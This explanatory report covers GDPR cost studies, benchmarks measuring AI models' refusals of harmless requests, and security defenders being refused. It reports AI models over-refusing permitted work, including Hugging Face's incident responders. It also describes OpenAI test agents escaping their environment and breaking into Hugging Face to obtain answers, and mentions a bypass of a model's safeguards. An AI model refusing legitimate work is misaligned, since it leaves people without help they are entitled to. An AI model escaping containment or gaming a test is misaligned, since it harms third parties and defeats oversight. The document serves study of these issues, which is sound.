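The published version, *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024), has a much smaller number. It reports that technology firms' profits fell by 2.1% and that their sales did not fall. The 2.1% figure is the better one to quote.

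Chen and colleagues also found that technology firms exposed to the GDPR filed about 30% more patent applications, with the clearest increase among small firms. Some of the new patents were for compliance tools, such as software that records what each user has consented to. The inventors can sell these tools, but for the companies that buy them they are a compliance cost, so an analyst who counts the patents as a benefit should also count what those companies spend.

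### Data storage and production costs

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026) provides some of the most reliable evidence on ordinary businesses. It uses seven years of records, provided by one of the largest cloud companies, of how much data customers stored and how much computing they did. The records come from billing, so they do not depend on what firms remember or choose to report. One co-author works at Microsoft Research, whose parent company sells cloud services.

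The economists used difference-in-differences to compare firms that used only European data centers with firms of similar size and industry that used only American ones. The two groups had followed the same trend before 2018. Two years after enforcement began, the European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than the comparison implied, though their storage may have grown more slowly rather than shrunk. The results were similar for firms that used no other cloud provider, so the European firms had probably not moved their data to a competitor.

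The GDPR is partly meant to make firms store less data. It requires them to collect no more than they need, so the 26% fall in storage can't be counted as an unintended burden. The fall in computing suggests that firms also gave up data they had been using, because a firm that deleted only unused files would have computed as much as before.

To estimate the cost, Demirer and colleagues first measured how easily firms can replace data with computing. They found it difficult to do: when data becomes 10% more expensive relative to computing, firms reduce their ratio of data to computing by only 3% to 4%. The economists then worked out how much more expensive data would have had to become to explain the change in European firms' behavior. The increase was 22% on average, as if the law had taxed data. It was 29% for the smallest fifth of firms and 14% for the largest fifth. Small firms also had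 fewer customers over whom to spread the fixed costs.

The effect on total costs was small. Storing and processing data makes up about 12% of a software firm's costs, and the GDPR made it about 5% more expensive, so total costs rose by about 0.6%. The rise was 0.16% in services and 0.08% in manufacturing. The economists put the cost for the three sectors together at €18.1 billion a year, but this figure is rough because they applied results from cloud customers to whole industries.

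These estimates fit reasonably well with the 2.1% fall in technology firms' profits. A firm with €100 of revenue and €90 of costs makes a profit of €10. If its costs rise by 0.6%, or €0.54, its profit falls by 5.4%, and a cost rise of 0.25% would reduce its profit by more than 2%.

The €18.1 billion excludes fixed costs, which burden small firms most, and any loss from products that nobody developed. It also excludes adjustments specific to multinational companies, such as moving data out of Europe.

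### Investment and data vendors

A fall in venture funding may be an early sign of missing products, because a startup that can't raise money may never launch one. Johnson reports that venture funding for technology firms fell after the GDPR, particularly for firms that rely heavily on data. Investors might have feared compliance costs or expected weaker ad revenue.

A fall in European deals relative to American ones overstates the worldwide loss if some investors moved their money from Europe to America. If they move ten deals a month, the gap changes by twenty, but the total stays the same.

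The GDPR also changed the market for data vendors, the companies that provide websites with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. A website now has to justify each vendor that receives personal data, and the easiest response is to drop some. Johnson's review found that websites used fewer vendors for a short time and that the market became more concentrated. *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe’s Privacy Regulation (GDPR)*, a law review article, cites a 2020 paper arguing that the law favored large online platforms in advertising.

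A market can become more concentrated even when its largest vendor loses customers. Suppose the largest vendor has 800 contracts with websites and its small rivals have 400 between them. If websites cancel 20 of the large vendor's contracts and 100 of the others, the large vendor's share rises from 67% to 72%. Websites could still suffer later if it uses its stronger position to raise prices.

### Foreign apps and null results

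*Impact of the GDPR on the Global Mobile App Market* found that foreign apps became more common among the most popular apps in Europe, although one might expect foreign developers to avoid the region if the GDPR were mainly a burden. The data cover the top 30 free apps in Apple's store each day in 155 countries, from March 2017 to April 2019. In EU countries and their close partners under the GDPR, the average number of foreign apps in the top 30 rose from 18.5 to 20.5, and the number from within the region fell from 9.4 to 7.7. The change was large compared with that in countries outside the GDPR.

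The researchers think the law reassured users that unfamiliar foreign apps would treat their data properly. Foreign apps gained most in categories that collect a lot of data and in countries where people worry most about privacy. European apps did not lose ground outside Europe, which they might have done if compliance had made them worse. American and Chinese apps accounted for much of the change, so a few global hits may have contributed. However, the result held when the researchers left out both countries.

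This is good evidence that the GDPR did not close Europe to foreign apps. But European developers lost places in the charts, and the evidence covers only the top 30, where the small developers who gave up would never have appeared.

Johnson concludes that most studies find harm to firms. The exceptions include research that found no apparent effect on connections between internet networks or on how much content websites published. Users who consented to tracking tended to be more valuable to firms than average, which made up for some of the lost data.

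Some of the apparent harm may come from the law's effect on measurement. If a website has 100 European visitors and 20 refuse tracking, its statistics may show 80. An economist relying on them will see a 20% fall in traffic that never happened. Spillovers can bias the results in the other direction. A Canadian shop that delivers to Europe has to comply too, and some global companies applied the same rules to all their customers. When the law also affects the comparison group, the estimated effect is too small.

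### The missing price of privacy

None of these studies measures the full benefit of the law. People don't buy the right to have their data deleted, and most apps are free, so economists can't infer the value of privacy from prices. They can look at which apps people choose, but users seldom know what an app does with their data. When Janßen and colleagues added sensitive permissions to their model, users appeared to prefer the apps that asked for more of them. This is probably because useful apps, such as maps, need more permissions, so the result is poor evidence that people like being tracked.

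The economists instead roughly compared users' losses with their privacy gains. Their main estimate implies a loss of about $29 per user per year. Earlier research suggested that each sensitive permission costs a user between $0.25 and $2.50 a year. The average app requested 1.42 such permissions before the GDPR and 1.32 afterward. For a typical person with 45 apps, that reduction of 0.10 permissions per app is worth between about $1 and $11 a year.

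The loss looks much larger than the gain, but the comparison is fragile. With the 17.5% estimate, the loss falls to about $16 per user, not far above the highest value for privacy. Both versions of the loss depend on dollar values that the economists distrust. The gain counts only permissions, leaving out better security, the right to delete data, and any limits on what companies do with the data after collecting it. But it may be too high, because permissions were already becoming less common before the law.

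When a law's benefit hasn't been priced, analysts usually count it as zero, so any cost makes the law look like a mistake. Ferwerda's accounts for money-laundering rules had the same problem. Janßen and colleagues avoid this error and say that their results alone cannot show whether the GDPR was a good idea.

A break-even analysis is more useful here. Demirer and colleagues' estimate of €18.1 billion a year is about €53 for each of the roughly 340 million people in the euro area. If better privacy is worth more than that each year to the average person, the benefit covers the added cost of using data, though not the fixed costs or the missing apps. Researchers can survey people about what they would pay, but the answers may be unreliable because few people have had to pay for privacy or know how likely they are to suffer from a leak.

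## Test sets that measure refusals of harmless requests

Economists who study the GDPR have to infer what the missing apps would have been worth. AI refusals are easier to study, because a researcher can send a harmless request to any model and read the reply. Several groups have published test sets of such requests, and their results vary widely because both the models and the requests differ.

### How an over-refusal test works

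Researchers write harmless requests that look dangerous, such as asking how to "kill" a running computer program. Everyday questions make a poor test because models refuse very few of them. The researchers also include dangerous requests as a control, since otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. They grade each response as full help, partial help or refusal.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless prompts of ten types and 200 dangerous ones, many of which differ from a harmless prompt by only a few words. The researchers graded the answers by hand. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the harmless prompts outright and partly refused another 21.6%. It treated a question about where to buy a can of coke as a request for illegal drugs. Much of the problem came from Meta's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the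 user's message. Without it, outright refusals fell to 14%. Meta dropped the system prompt after the researchers and others complained.

A year later, *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a much larger set of 80,000 prompts. One AI model rewrote harmful requests into harmless ones, and three others voted on whether the results were safe. The researchers then added 600 dangerous prompts. They also picked out about 1,000 hard prompts that several leading models had refused, a selection that raises refusal rates on the hard set. Claude 2.1, an early Anthropic model, refused 73% of the full set and 99.8% of the hard one.

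Some of the hard prompts may also deserve refusal. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that passed the vote were harmful. That would be up to about 1,400 of the 80,000, more than the whole hard set. Harmful prompts are the most likely to end up in the hard set because models refuse them.

In OR-Bench's tests of 32 models, those that refused more dangerous prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation among 21 mostly older models whose weights are public, which suggests the trade-off is not fixed. One of them, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of dangerous ones, while a small Qwen model refused 0.8% and gave harmful answers to 0.16%. The studies also measured safety differently, since OR-Bench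 counts any answer to a dangerous prompt as a failure, while Al Hasan and Biswas count only answers with harmful content.

### Newer sets and current models

Both early sets consist of single questions. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) contains 340 harmless and 240 dangerous single prompts, plus 30 scenarios for longer conversations, such as games and translation exercises, with 20 prompts each. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused only 3.9% of the harmless single prompts, but in the longer conversations it complied only a little more than 60% of the time on average. Many of the prompts in those conversations would be dangerous outside their scenario, so some of the extra caution may be reasonable.

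By August 2026 the older sets had become too easy. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six current models on 7,664 prompts from ten public collections and found the classic over-refusal sets "close to saturated". On the hard part of OR-Bench, however, a safety classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%.

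Two other 2026 test sets measure ability rather than safety, but their creators also counted refusals. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) covers laboratory procedures in biology, and *GlobeBench* (2026) tests how well models can simulate an environment in text. The results for Claude Opus 5 could hardly be further apart:

| Test set | Type of request | Refused or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| *BenchBench-Protocol* | Laboratory procedures | 0% |
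| OR-Bench, hard prompts | Harmless requests that look dangerous | 23.6% |
| *GlobeBench* | Simulated environments | 64.0% |

Nearly all of the Claude refusals in *GlobeBench* cited restrictions on cybersecurity content. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41.4% of the same kind of items. When the two models answered, they passed 44% and 45% of items. If refusals count as failures, their scores drop to about 16% and 26%, so most of the apparent difference in ability comes from the safeguards.

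The ranking of companies also depends on which requests a test set includes. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7.1% of the laboratory procedures, while Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models refused none.

### RefusalBench

A model that refuses a biology question may be reacting to the task or to the organism. To try to separate the two, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote three versions of each of the 47 protein-design tasks in *RefusalBench*. The versions differ mainly in the biological risk of the target. One task is to design a protein that binds tightly to another protein. In the harmless version the target is an ordinary human protein, in the borderline version it comes from the tuberculosis bacterium, and in the dual-use version it is a bacterial toxin that the US government tightly regulates.

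In May 2026 the researchers sent each of the 141 prompts to 19 models, five times per model because answers vary between attempts. Three AI judges graded most of the answers on a five-step scale from full help to no usable answer, and the most common grade became the final one. No judge graded a model from its own company.

Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. On the harmless versions alone, Kimi refused 91.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% and GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%. Thirteen of the 19 models refused 6% or less.

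A model that rarely refuses harmless requests may also rarely refuse harmful ones. The researchers also wrote 15 prompts that openly asked for help with something harmful. Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only one of 75 attempts.

### The provider effect

Anthropic's four models refused far more than most of the others:

| Version of the task | Anthropic's models | Other companies' models |
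|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 43.8% | 12.9% |
| Borderline | 93.1% | 16.5% |
| Dual-use | 100% | 25.2% |

After adjusting for the type of task and the level of risk, Weidener and colleagues estimate that the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. Odds are the number of refusals divided by the number of answers, so this doesn't mean 21 times as many refusals. On harmless tasks, Anthropic's models refused about 3.4 times as often. The estimate is imprecise because it compares four similar Anthropic models with 14 others. Allowing for that, the true figure could be from about 6 to 78.

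The researchers attribute the effect to the access path more than to the model. The access path is everything between the user's request and the reply, including any filters the provider has added. Part of their evidence is that 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals fell under a single reason, "safety policy". But the researchers automatically assigned that reason to filtered replies, which weakens the evidence because at least some of the uniformity comes from their own labeling.

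Their second experiment is more convincing. They tested five models on 36 of the prompts, using four alternative system prompts. With an instruction to refuse if in doubt, Amazon's Nova Pro went from refusing almost nothing to refusing 86.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7% of the harmless tasks with or without that instruction. A separate filter largely unaffected by the system prompt would explain this, but would less easily explain why Sonnet's rate rose to 61.7% when the system prompt described the user as a credentialed researcher.

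*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) could distinguish filter blocks from model refusals more directly, because blocked requests returned recognizable error messages. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the paper's routine biology tasks before GPT-5.5 could respond, and the model itself declined only 4%. The distinction is useful to legitimate users because a provider can loosen a filter, or switch it off for selected customers, without retraining the model.

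### Youden's J

Two models with the same refusal rate can differ completely in judgment. Suppose each receives 100 harmless and 100 dangerous requests:

| | Harmless requests refused | Dangerous requests refused | Overall refusal rate | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 90 | 50% | 0.8 |
| Model B | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0 |

Youden's J, a measure from medical testing, is the share of dangerous requests refused minus the share of harmless requests refused. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses at random scores 0.

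Weidener and colleagues count the dual-use versions as the dangerous requests and leave out the borderline ones. xAI's Grok 4.20 did best, refusing 81.7% of dual-use tasks and 3.0% of harmless ones. This gave it a J of 0.787, although six models had higher overall refusal rates.

Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.234, down 65% from about 0.669 for the two previous versions. The whole fall came from harmless tasks, where refusals rose from about a third to 76.6%. All three versions refused every dual-use task, so Opus 4.7 could not improve on the earlier versions there.

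The subtraction is correct, but the paper is inconsistent about what counts as a refusal. Both its methods and results sections include outright refusals, but the methods section adds unusable answers, while the results section adds answers that dodge the task. The published rates match the results section's definition. The choice hardly affects Anthropic's models, which nearly always refused outright on dual-use tasks. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, the methods section's definition would lower the dual-use refusal rate from 42.1% to 31.0%.

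A bigger problem is that the dual-use tasks may not deserve refusal at all. A protein that binds to a toxin could lead to an antidote. Wintermute and colleagues include a very similar request, for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, among their routine tasks because it resembles antivenom research. Refusing such a request raises a model's J in RefusalBench but counts as refusing legitimate work in their test.

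Weidener and colleagues also calculate J with the 15 openly harmful prompts in place of the dual-use tasks:

| Model | Harmless refused | Dual-use refused | Openly harmful refused | J (dual-use) | J (openly harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.132 | 0.922 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.667 | 0.667 |
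| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.038 | 0.085 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro goes from a poor score to the second best of the 19 models. The last column is the better measure for anyone who thinks most of the dual-use tasks are legitimate research, although openly harmful requests are also much easier to recognize. Opus 4.7 scores equally badly either way, so the finding that it got worse does not depend on whether those tasks are legitimate.

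J also doesn't account for how common dangerous requests are or how much harm they do. Grok refused 30.3 percentage points fewer harmless tasks than Claude Opus 4.6, and 18.3 points fewer dual-use ones. If those differences held in real use, and there were a million harmless requests for every dangerous one, choosing Grok would prevent about 1.7 million wrongful refusals for each extra dangerous request it answered (303,000 ÷ 0.183). Grok would then be the better choice unless that one answer did more harm than all those refusals. That is very unlikely if the answer helped with a typical fraud, but it might be the case if the answer helped someone make a pandemic virus.

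### Partial help and mistaken judges

In RefusalBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17% of the dual-use tasks, gave full help with 16.2% and gave partial help with 64.3%. Counting only refusals would score this partial help as success. Nine of the 18 leading models refused fewer than half of the dual-use tasks but gave only partial help with at least a tenth of them. On harmless tasks, roughly 18% of all answers were partial and 20% were refusals.

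RefusalBench makes it hard to tell how much users lose from partial answers, because it puts very different answers in that category. A complete protocol with a warning at the top delays the reader by a few seconds, while an answer that leaves out the crucial step may be useless. An answer may also be incomplete because the model lacked the information. The judges linked only 32.4% of the nine models' partial answers on dual-use tasks to a safety concern, so safeguards may not have caused most of them.

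AI judges have difficulty recognizing partial refusals. When Röttger and colleagues had GPT-4 grade Llama 2's answers to the harmless prompts, it found partial refusals in 5.6% of cases, while human graders found them in 21.6%. Newer judges are presumably better, but they can still fail badly. In the system-prompt experiment, Weidener and colleagues had to replace two of their three judges. One of the replacements applied the label "non-responsive" to 58.1% of the answers it graded, including long technical ones. Counting that label as a refusal raised DeepSeek-R1's measured refusal rate without a system prompt from 15.0% to 93.3%.

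The researchers found the error by reading the answers. In the main experiment, the original judges mostly agreed with each other. Al Hasan and Biswas also found that two AI judges gave very similar over-refusal rates, although the judges disagreed much more about which answers were harmful. Judge error is therefore a reason to check a sample by hand rather than dismiss the large differences between models.

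### Who writes the prompts

Weidener and colleagues work for Applied Scientific Intelligence, a company that builds AI tools for this kind of research and would benefit if models refused less of it. Their code and main prompts are public, so outsiders can check the counts. A commercial interest would be more likely to influence which requests they chose and which they called harmless than to influence the counts.

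Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of models and software on 61 routine tasks from published research and 46 tasks with a hidden hazard. Most combinations refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. The routine requests often contained alarming words, while the hazards were in attached files, such as the sequence of a toxic protein. Some of the researchers work for LatchBio, which sells a platform for biologists, and the team doesn't regard the routine tasks as perfectly safe.

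SecureBio, an organization that works to prevent biological catastrophes, has the opposite reason for bias. For *BioTIER*, its researchers Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) wrote 398 prompts that models should refuse to answer for ordinary users and 144 that they should answer. Most of the 52 models tested answered most of the permitted prompts, and a model could refuse more of the high-risk prompts without refusing more of the rest.

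These results conflict less than they seem to, because many of the permitted prompts in BioTIER ask for general or widely known information, while RefusalBench asks for detailed design plans. BioTIER also lists general methods of virus engineering as content to refuse, although it would allow them for verified scientists. Models may therefore rarely refuse a student's textbook questions but very often refuse requests from a scientist designing proteins.

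### Why the rates do not describe users

None of these sets weights its prompts by how often people ask them. GPT-4 refused 16 of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest (6.4%), and 13 of the 16 asked for private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that such questions are unlikely to come up in normal use. The 6.4% rate is therefore very weak evidence of what GPT-4's users experienced.

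Even within one profession, how often users are refused depends on their mix of tasks. In RefusalBench, Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of harmless tasks that involved predicting a protein's structure and 100% of those that involved making a protein more stable. The average of 43.8% reflects the researchers' mix of tasks. If 90% of a laboratory's requests were about structure and 10% about stability, the models would refuse about 19% of them. If the proportions were reversed, they would refuse about 91%.

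The effect on users as a whole could be tiny. If one request in 10,000 resembled the harmless tasks in RefusalBench, refusing 43.8% of such requests would add about 0.004 percentage points to the overall refusal rate.

A refusal rate also doesn't measure what happens after the refusal. A person can reword the question and may get an answer within a minute, but an automated system that designs proteins in several steps may stop if the model refuses one step. Most of the tests send each prompt in a new conversation and don't follow up, so they count every refusal equally.

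Good results are even harder to interpret than bad ones. Röttger and colleagues warn that a model that fails on a type of prompt has a real weakness, but one that passes may still handle other requests badly. Test sets work best for comparing models, or versions of one model, on the same requests. To estimate how many people refusals affect and how much those people lose, researchers need requests from real work, whether from a live security competition or a provider's own traffic.

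## Security defenders refused by AI models

Safeguards have particular trouble with computer security because defenders study the same programs that attackers use. After a break-in, a defender may need to find out how malware (malicious software) survives a restart. Someone writing malware would ask the same question in much the same words. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private codebase for common vulnerabilities, which could come from the company's own security team or from an intruder.

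The paper suggests that developers weigh five properties of a request: how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much harm the attack could do, how much the answer would help defenders, how often legitimate users ask for it, and how complex the task is. Frequency matters because refusing a type of request that comes mostly from defenders will mostly hurt defenders.

### Requests from a student competition

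In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues, all at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers, measured how often models refuse defenders. They used 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which American student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Unlike the prompts in RefusalBench, which researchers wrote, these requests came from people who needed the answers.

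The study covers Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. All three date from 2024, and their developers have long since replaced them.

| Requests | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| All requests | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| System hardening (making a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
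| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With a security keyword, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without a security keyword | 11.2% |
| With a statement that the user had authorization | 21.8% |
| Without such a statement | 11.6% |

"Refusal" here includes deflections, such as advice to consult a professional, and vague help that avoids usable details. In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a summary for Scale AI's website, Campbell (2026) contradicts the paper by describing the whole 12.2% as outright refusals.

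The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it contained certain phrases, but some of those phrases also occur in helpful answers. For example, a correct analysis that called a file "potentially malicious" would count as a refusal. Such phrases are presumably more common in answers about malware than in answers about logs. This could explain part of the difference between tasks, and part of the difference between requests with and without keywords.

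Three of the researchers checked 200 replies by hand. The phrase search had flagged 100 of them as refusals, the researchers counted 70, and the two methods agreed on 160 replies. These figures imply that the search wrongly flagged 35 replies and missed five refusals.

Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper limits, but the overall rate may not be one. The search flagged only 12.2% of all replies, so the hand-checked sample must have contained far more flagged replies than a random sample would. If the same error rates held in the full set, about 189 of the 291 flagged replies would be real refusals, and the search would have missed about 105 among the other 2,099. The total would be 294, close to the published 291, but more than a third of those refusals would be replies the search missed. The estimate of 105 is rough because it depends on five missed cases.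 Still, the overall rate could be about right even if the comparisons between groups are very inaccurate.

The paper also doesn't give the number of requests for each task. The 43.8% refusal rate for system hardening could be 7 refusals out of 16 or 70 out of 160. If the sample was as small as 16, system hardening may not be the task that models refuse most.

### Keywords and statements of authorization

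Requests containing alarming words were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other requests. This suggests that the words cause refusals, but they can't have caused most of them. The published percentages imply that only about 5% of the requests contained a keyword, and those requests produced about 36 of the 291 refusals. If keywords had made no difference, the overall refusal rate would have been 11.2% instead of 12.2%.

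In a further test that supports this, the researchers trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. A classifier that used only the presence of keywords or a statement of authorization scored 0.57, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One that used a numerical representation of the whole request scored 0.83. Campbell and colleagues infer that models react to a request's overall resemblance to harmful ones. This is plausible, but the classifiers were predicting the results of the phrase search, including its mistakes.

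Surprisingly, models refused requests more often when students mentioned that they were on the defending team or in a sanctioned competition. The researchers suggest that such statements mark a request as sensitive, or that models have learned to distrust them because attackers make false claims. Alternatively, students may have mentioned their authorization mainly when asking for something that looked dangerous.

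To separate these explanations, the researchers had the requests rewritten without the statement, keeping the technical task the same. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence of cause than the original comparison, but it is still weak. The researchers appear to have rewritten only requests that a model had already refused. Models' answers vary between attempts, so some of those requests would probably have succeeded if sent again unchanged, while requests that had already been answered had no chance to become refusals. The fall also amounts to only about ten refusals. A fair test would send every request several times, both with and without the statement.

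The study's highest rate, 50%, is for requests that contained both a keyword and a statement of authorization. The percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests.

A user's claim to be authorized is weak evidence, because an attacker can type the same words. Some developers therefore run verification programs for defenders instead of relying on what users say about themselves.

The competition could also have shown whether refusals made teams worse at defending their systems. Campbell and colleagues say they calculated the correlation between teams' refusal rates and their scores, but they do not report the result.

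### Evidence from newer models

Evidence on current models is patchier. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* reports that ordinary defensive work by a researcher at SANS, a security training organization, was sent to a weaker model. This work included incident response and basic forensics. Box also points out that Anthropic's average of under 5% of sessions affected may not apply to security teams, who ask about the blocked subjects all day.

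Endor Labs, by contrast, reported no friction from the guardrails when it tested whether Fable 5 could write secure code on 200 tasks. The two reports are compatible because investigating a break-in usually requires showing the model an attack, while a programmer can write secure code without doing so.

Even log analysis, which had no refusals in the competition study, may now meet some. When Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, tested current models on investigating logs, it allowed a limited number of retries after guardrail refusals. It counted a result only if all four AI reviewers on a panel produced valid reports. This is a sensible way to compare the models' skill, but the scores leave out the time a real analyst would spend on retries.

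*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) also covers cases where the model should refuse. These include nine tasks that tell AI agents to probe real websites without permission, such as an airport's parking page and a power company's outage map. An agent that helped every defender in the competition might also accept these tasks.

### The Hugging Face breach

A July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, is an example of the harm refusals can do. OpenAI was testing its own models on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents escaped from the test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, and broke in to get them. Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*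 (2026), recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from July 9 to July 13.

Hugging Face's security team wanted AI to help it read these records and first tried hosted models, which run on their developers' computers. The team had to submit large numbers of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the safeguards could not tell "an incident responder from an attacker". Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the company later named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had refused a large part of the work.

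The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face has not said how much time it lost by switching. It published its first account on Thursday, July 16, and wrote that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week. The failed attempt, the switch and the initial analysis must therefore have happened within a few days, and the switch may have taken only hours. The company also has not said whether the intruders were still active when the refusals happened.

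Missed alerts probably gave the intruders more time than the refusals did. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) summarizes the company's own findings that several security tools had detected something, but nobody connected the signals or gave the alerts high enough priority. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between July 11 and July 13, so the missed alerts may have given them up to two days.

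Running its own model also helped Hugging Face keep the attackers' data and the stolen passwords within its systems. The company now advises defenders to have such a model ready before an incident. A firm that follows this advice will lose less time to refusals but will spend money on a standby system. A study that measured only delays would miss that part of the burden.

### Time lost as a measure of cost

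Time lost is a better measure of this burden than the number of refusals. It is the time a task took minus the time it would have taken if the model had answered. Suppose a security team sends 200 requests during a shift and the model refuses 24 of them, close to the 12.2% rate in the competition. The team resolves 20 of the refusals, which adds two minutes to each task, but has to do the other four tasks by hand, which adds an hour to each. It loses 4 hours and 40 minutes in total, 86% of it on those four tasks.

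The loss also depends on what else the team can use. Suppose an analysis takes six hours with a model that doesn't refuse and three days by hand. A company that can set up another model in two hours loses two hours to a refusal, while a company with no alternative loses 66 hours. Hugging Face was unusually well placed to switch models because open models are its business.

A delay is much more harmful while an intruder is still inside. If five employees at $100 an hour each lose two hours after the intruder has gone, the delay costs $1,000 in wages and perhaps little else. During an attack, the intruder also gains two hours. On July 11, the busiest day of the Hugging Face attack, the agents took 7,677 actions, or about 320 an hour, according to noze's summary. A two-hour delay that day would have given them time for about 640 more, though most of their actions failed.

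When the defender is an automated agent, a refusal may leave the system exposed as well as delay the work. A person who gets a refusal knows about it, but an agent might report the job as finished. Campbell and colleagues describe an agent that analyzes malware and then hardens the affected system. If the competition's refusal rates applied and the refusals were independent, the agent would complete both steps without a refusal only 37% of the time (0.657 × 0.562). Refusals probably cluster in the same incidents, which would raise that figure.

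### The "safety penalty" and the developers' reply

In *The safety penalty*, an article for Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) uses the title phrase to mean the time defenders lose to refusals, and says that attackers do not face this penalty. Bianco recommends that security teams track how often their models refuse and keep an alternative that they control. Cisco Talos sells incident response services, so it has an interest in persuading companies that they are unprepared. Bianco also says that switching models delayed Hugging Face's response, which is likely, but Hugging Face did not report this in its own disclosure.

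Stricter safeguards would also hinder criminals who prefer hosted models, so it is too strong to claim that attackers bear no burden. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes an attacker who used Anthropic's Claude Code for most of the work and OpenAI's Codex for some of it, though the safeguards evidently did not stop this attacker. Bianco's argument becomes stronger as open models catch up, because a blocked attacker can then easily switch to one. Safeguards would then displace attackers and burden defenders, with little gain in security.

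Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, made a similar argument in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an incident. Delangue's business depends on open models. The company was more cautious in its written disclosure, saying that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

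OpenAI replied by adding Hugging Face to its trusted access program and encouraging other defenders to apply. However, Hugging Face had said that Anthropic's models, not OpenAI's, refused. Security Point Break (2026) describes Anthropic's general approach as a bet that trusted access can give defenders advanced tools without giving them to everyone else.

The breach is also an argument for safeguards. For the test, OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals and switched off the classifiers it uses in its public products. OpenAI maintains in its technical report that its production safeguards would have detected the agents' activity as unsafe. The company is judging its own safeguards, and detecting an attack is not the same as stopping it, but the incident still counts against removing restrictions from models.

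Developers also have reason to fear being too permissive. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, after reports that someone had bypassed Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, according to Forlini. A developer that is penalized for misuse but not for refusing legitimate users will probably be too cautious. Trusted access can reduce the harm refusals do to defenders if they apply before an attack, since a team responding to one has no time to wait for approval.

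## Claude Fable 5 and its blocked requests in 2026

Fable 5, one of the models that refused requests from Hugging Face's security team, runs behind safety classifiers that Anthropic first described in January 2025. The company's published rates for these systems range from 0.05% to just under 5%. The rates measure different things, and nearly all come from Anthropic.

### The classifiers before Fable 5

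Anthropic calls its filters constitutional classifiers because it trains them from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. The list for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. An AI model writes example conversations on each subject, and the classifier learns from them to distinguish permitted conversations from forbidden ones.

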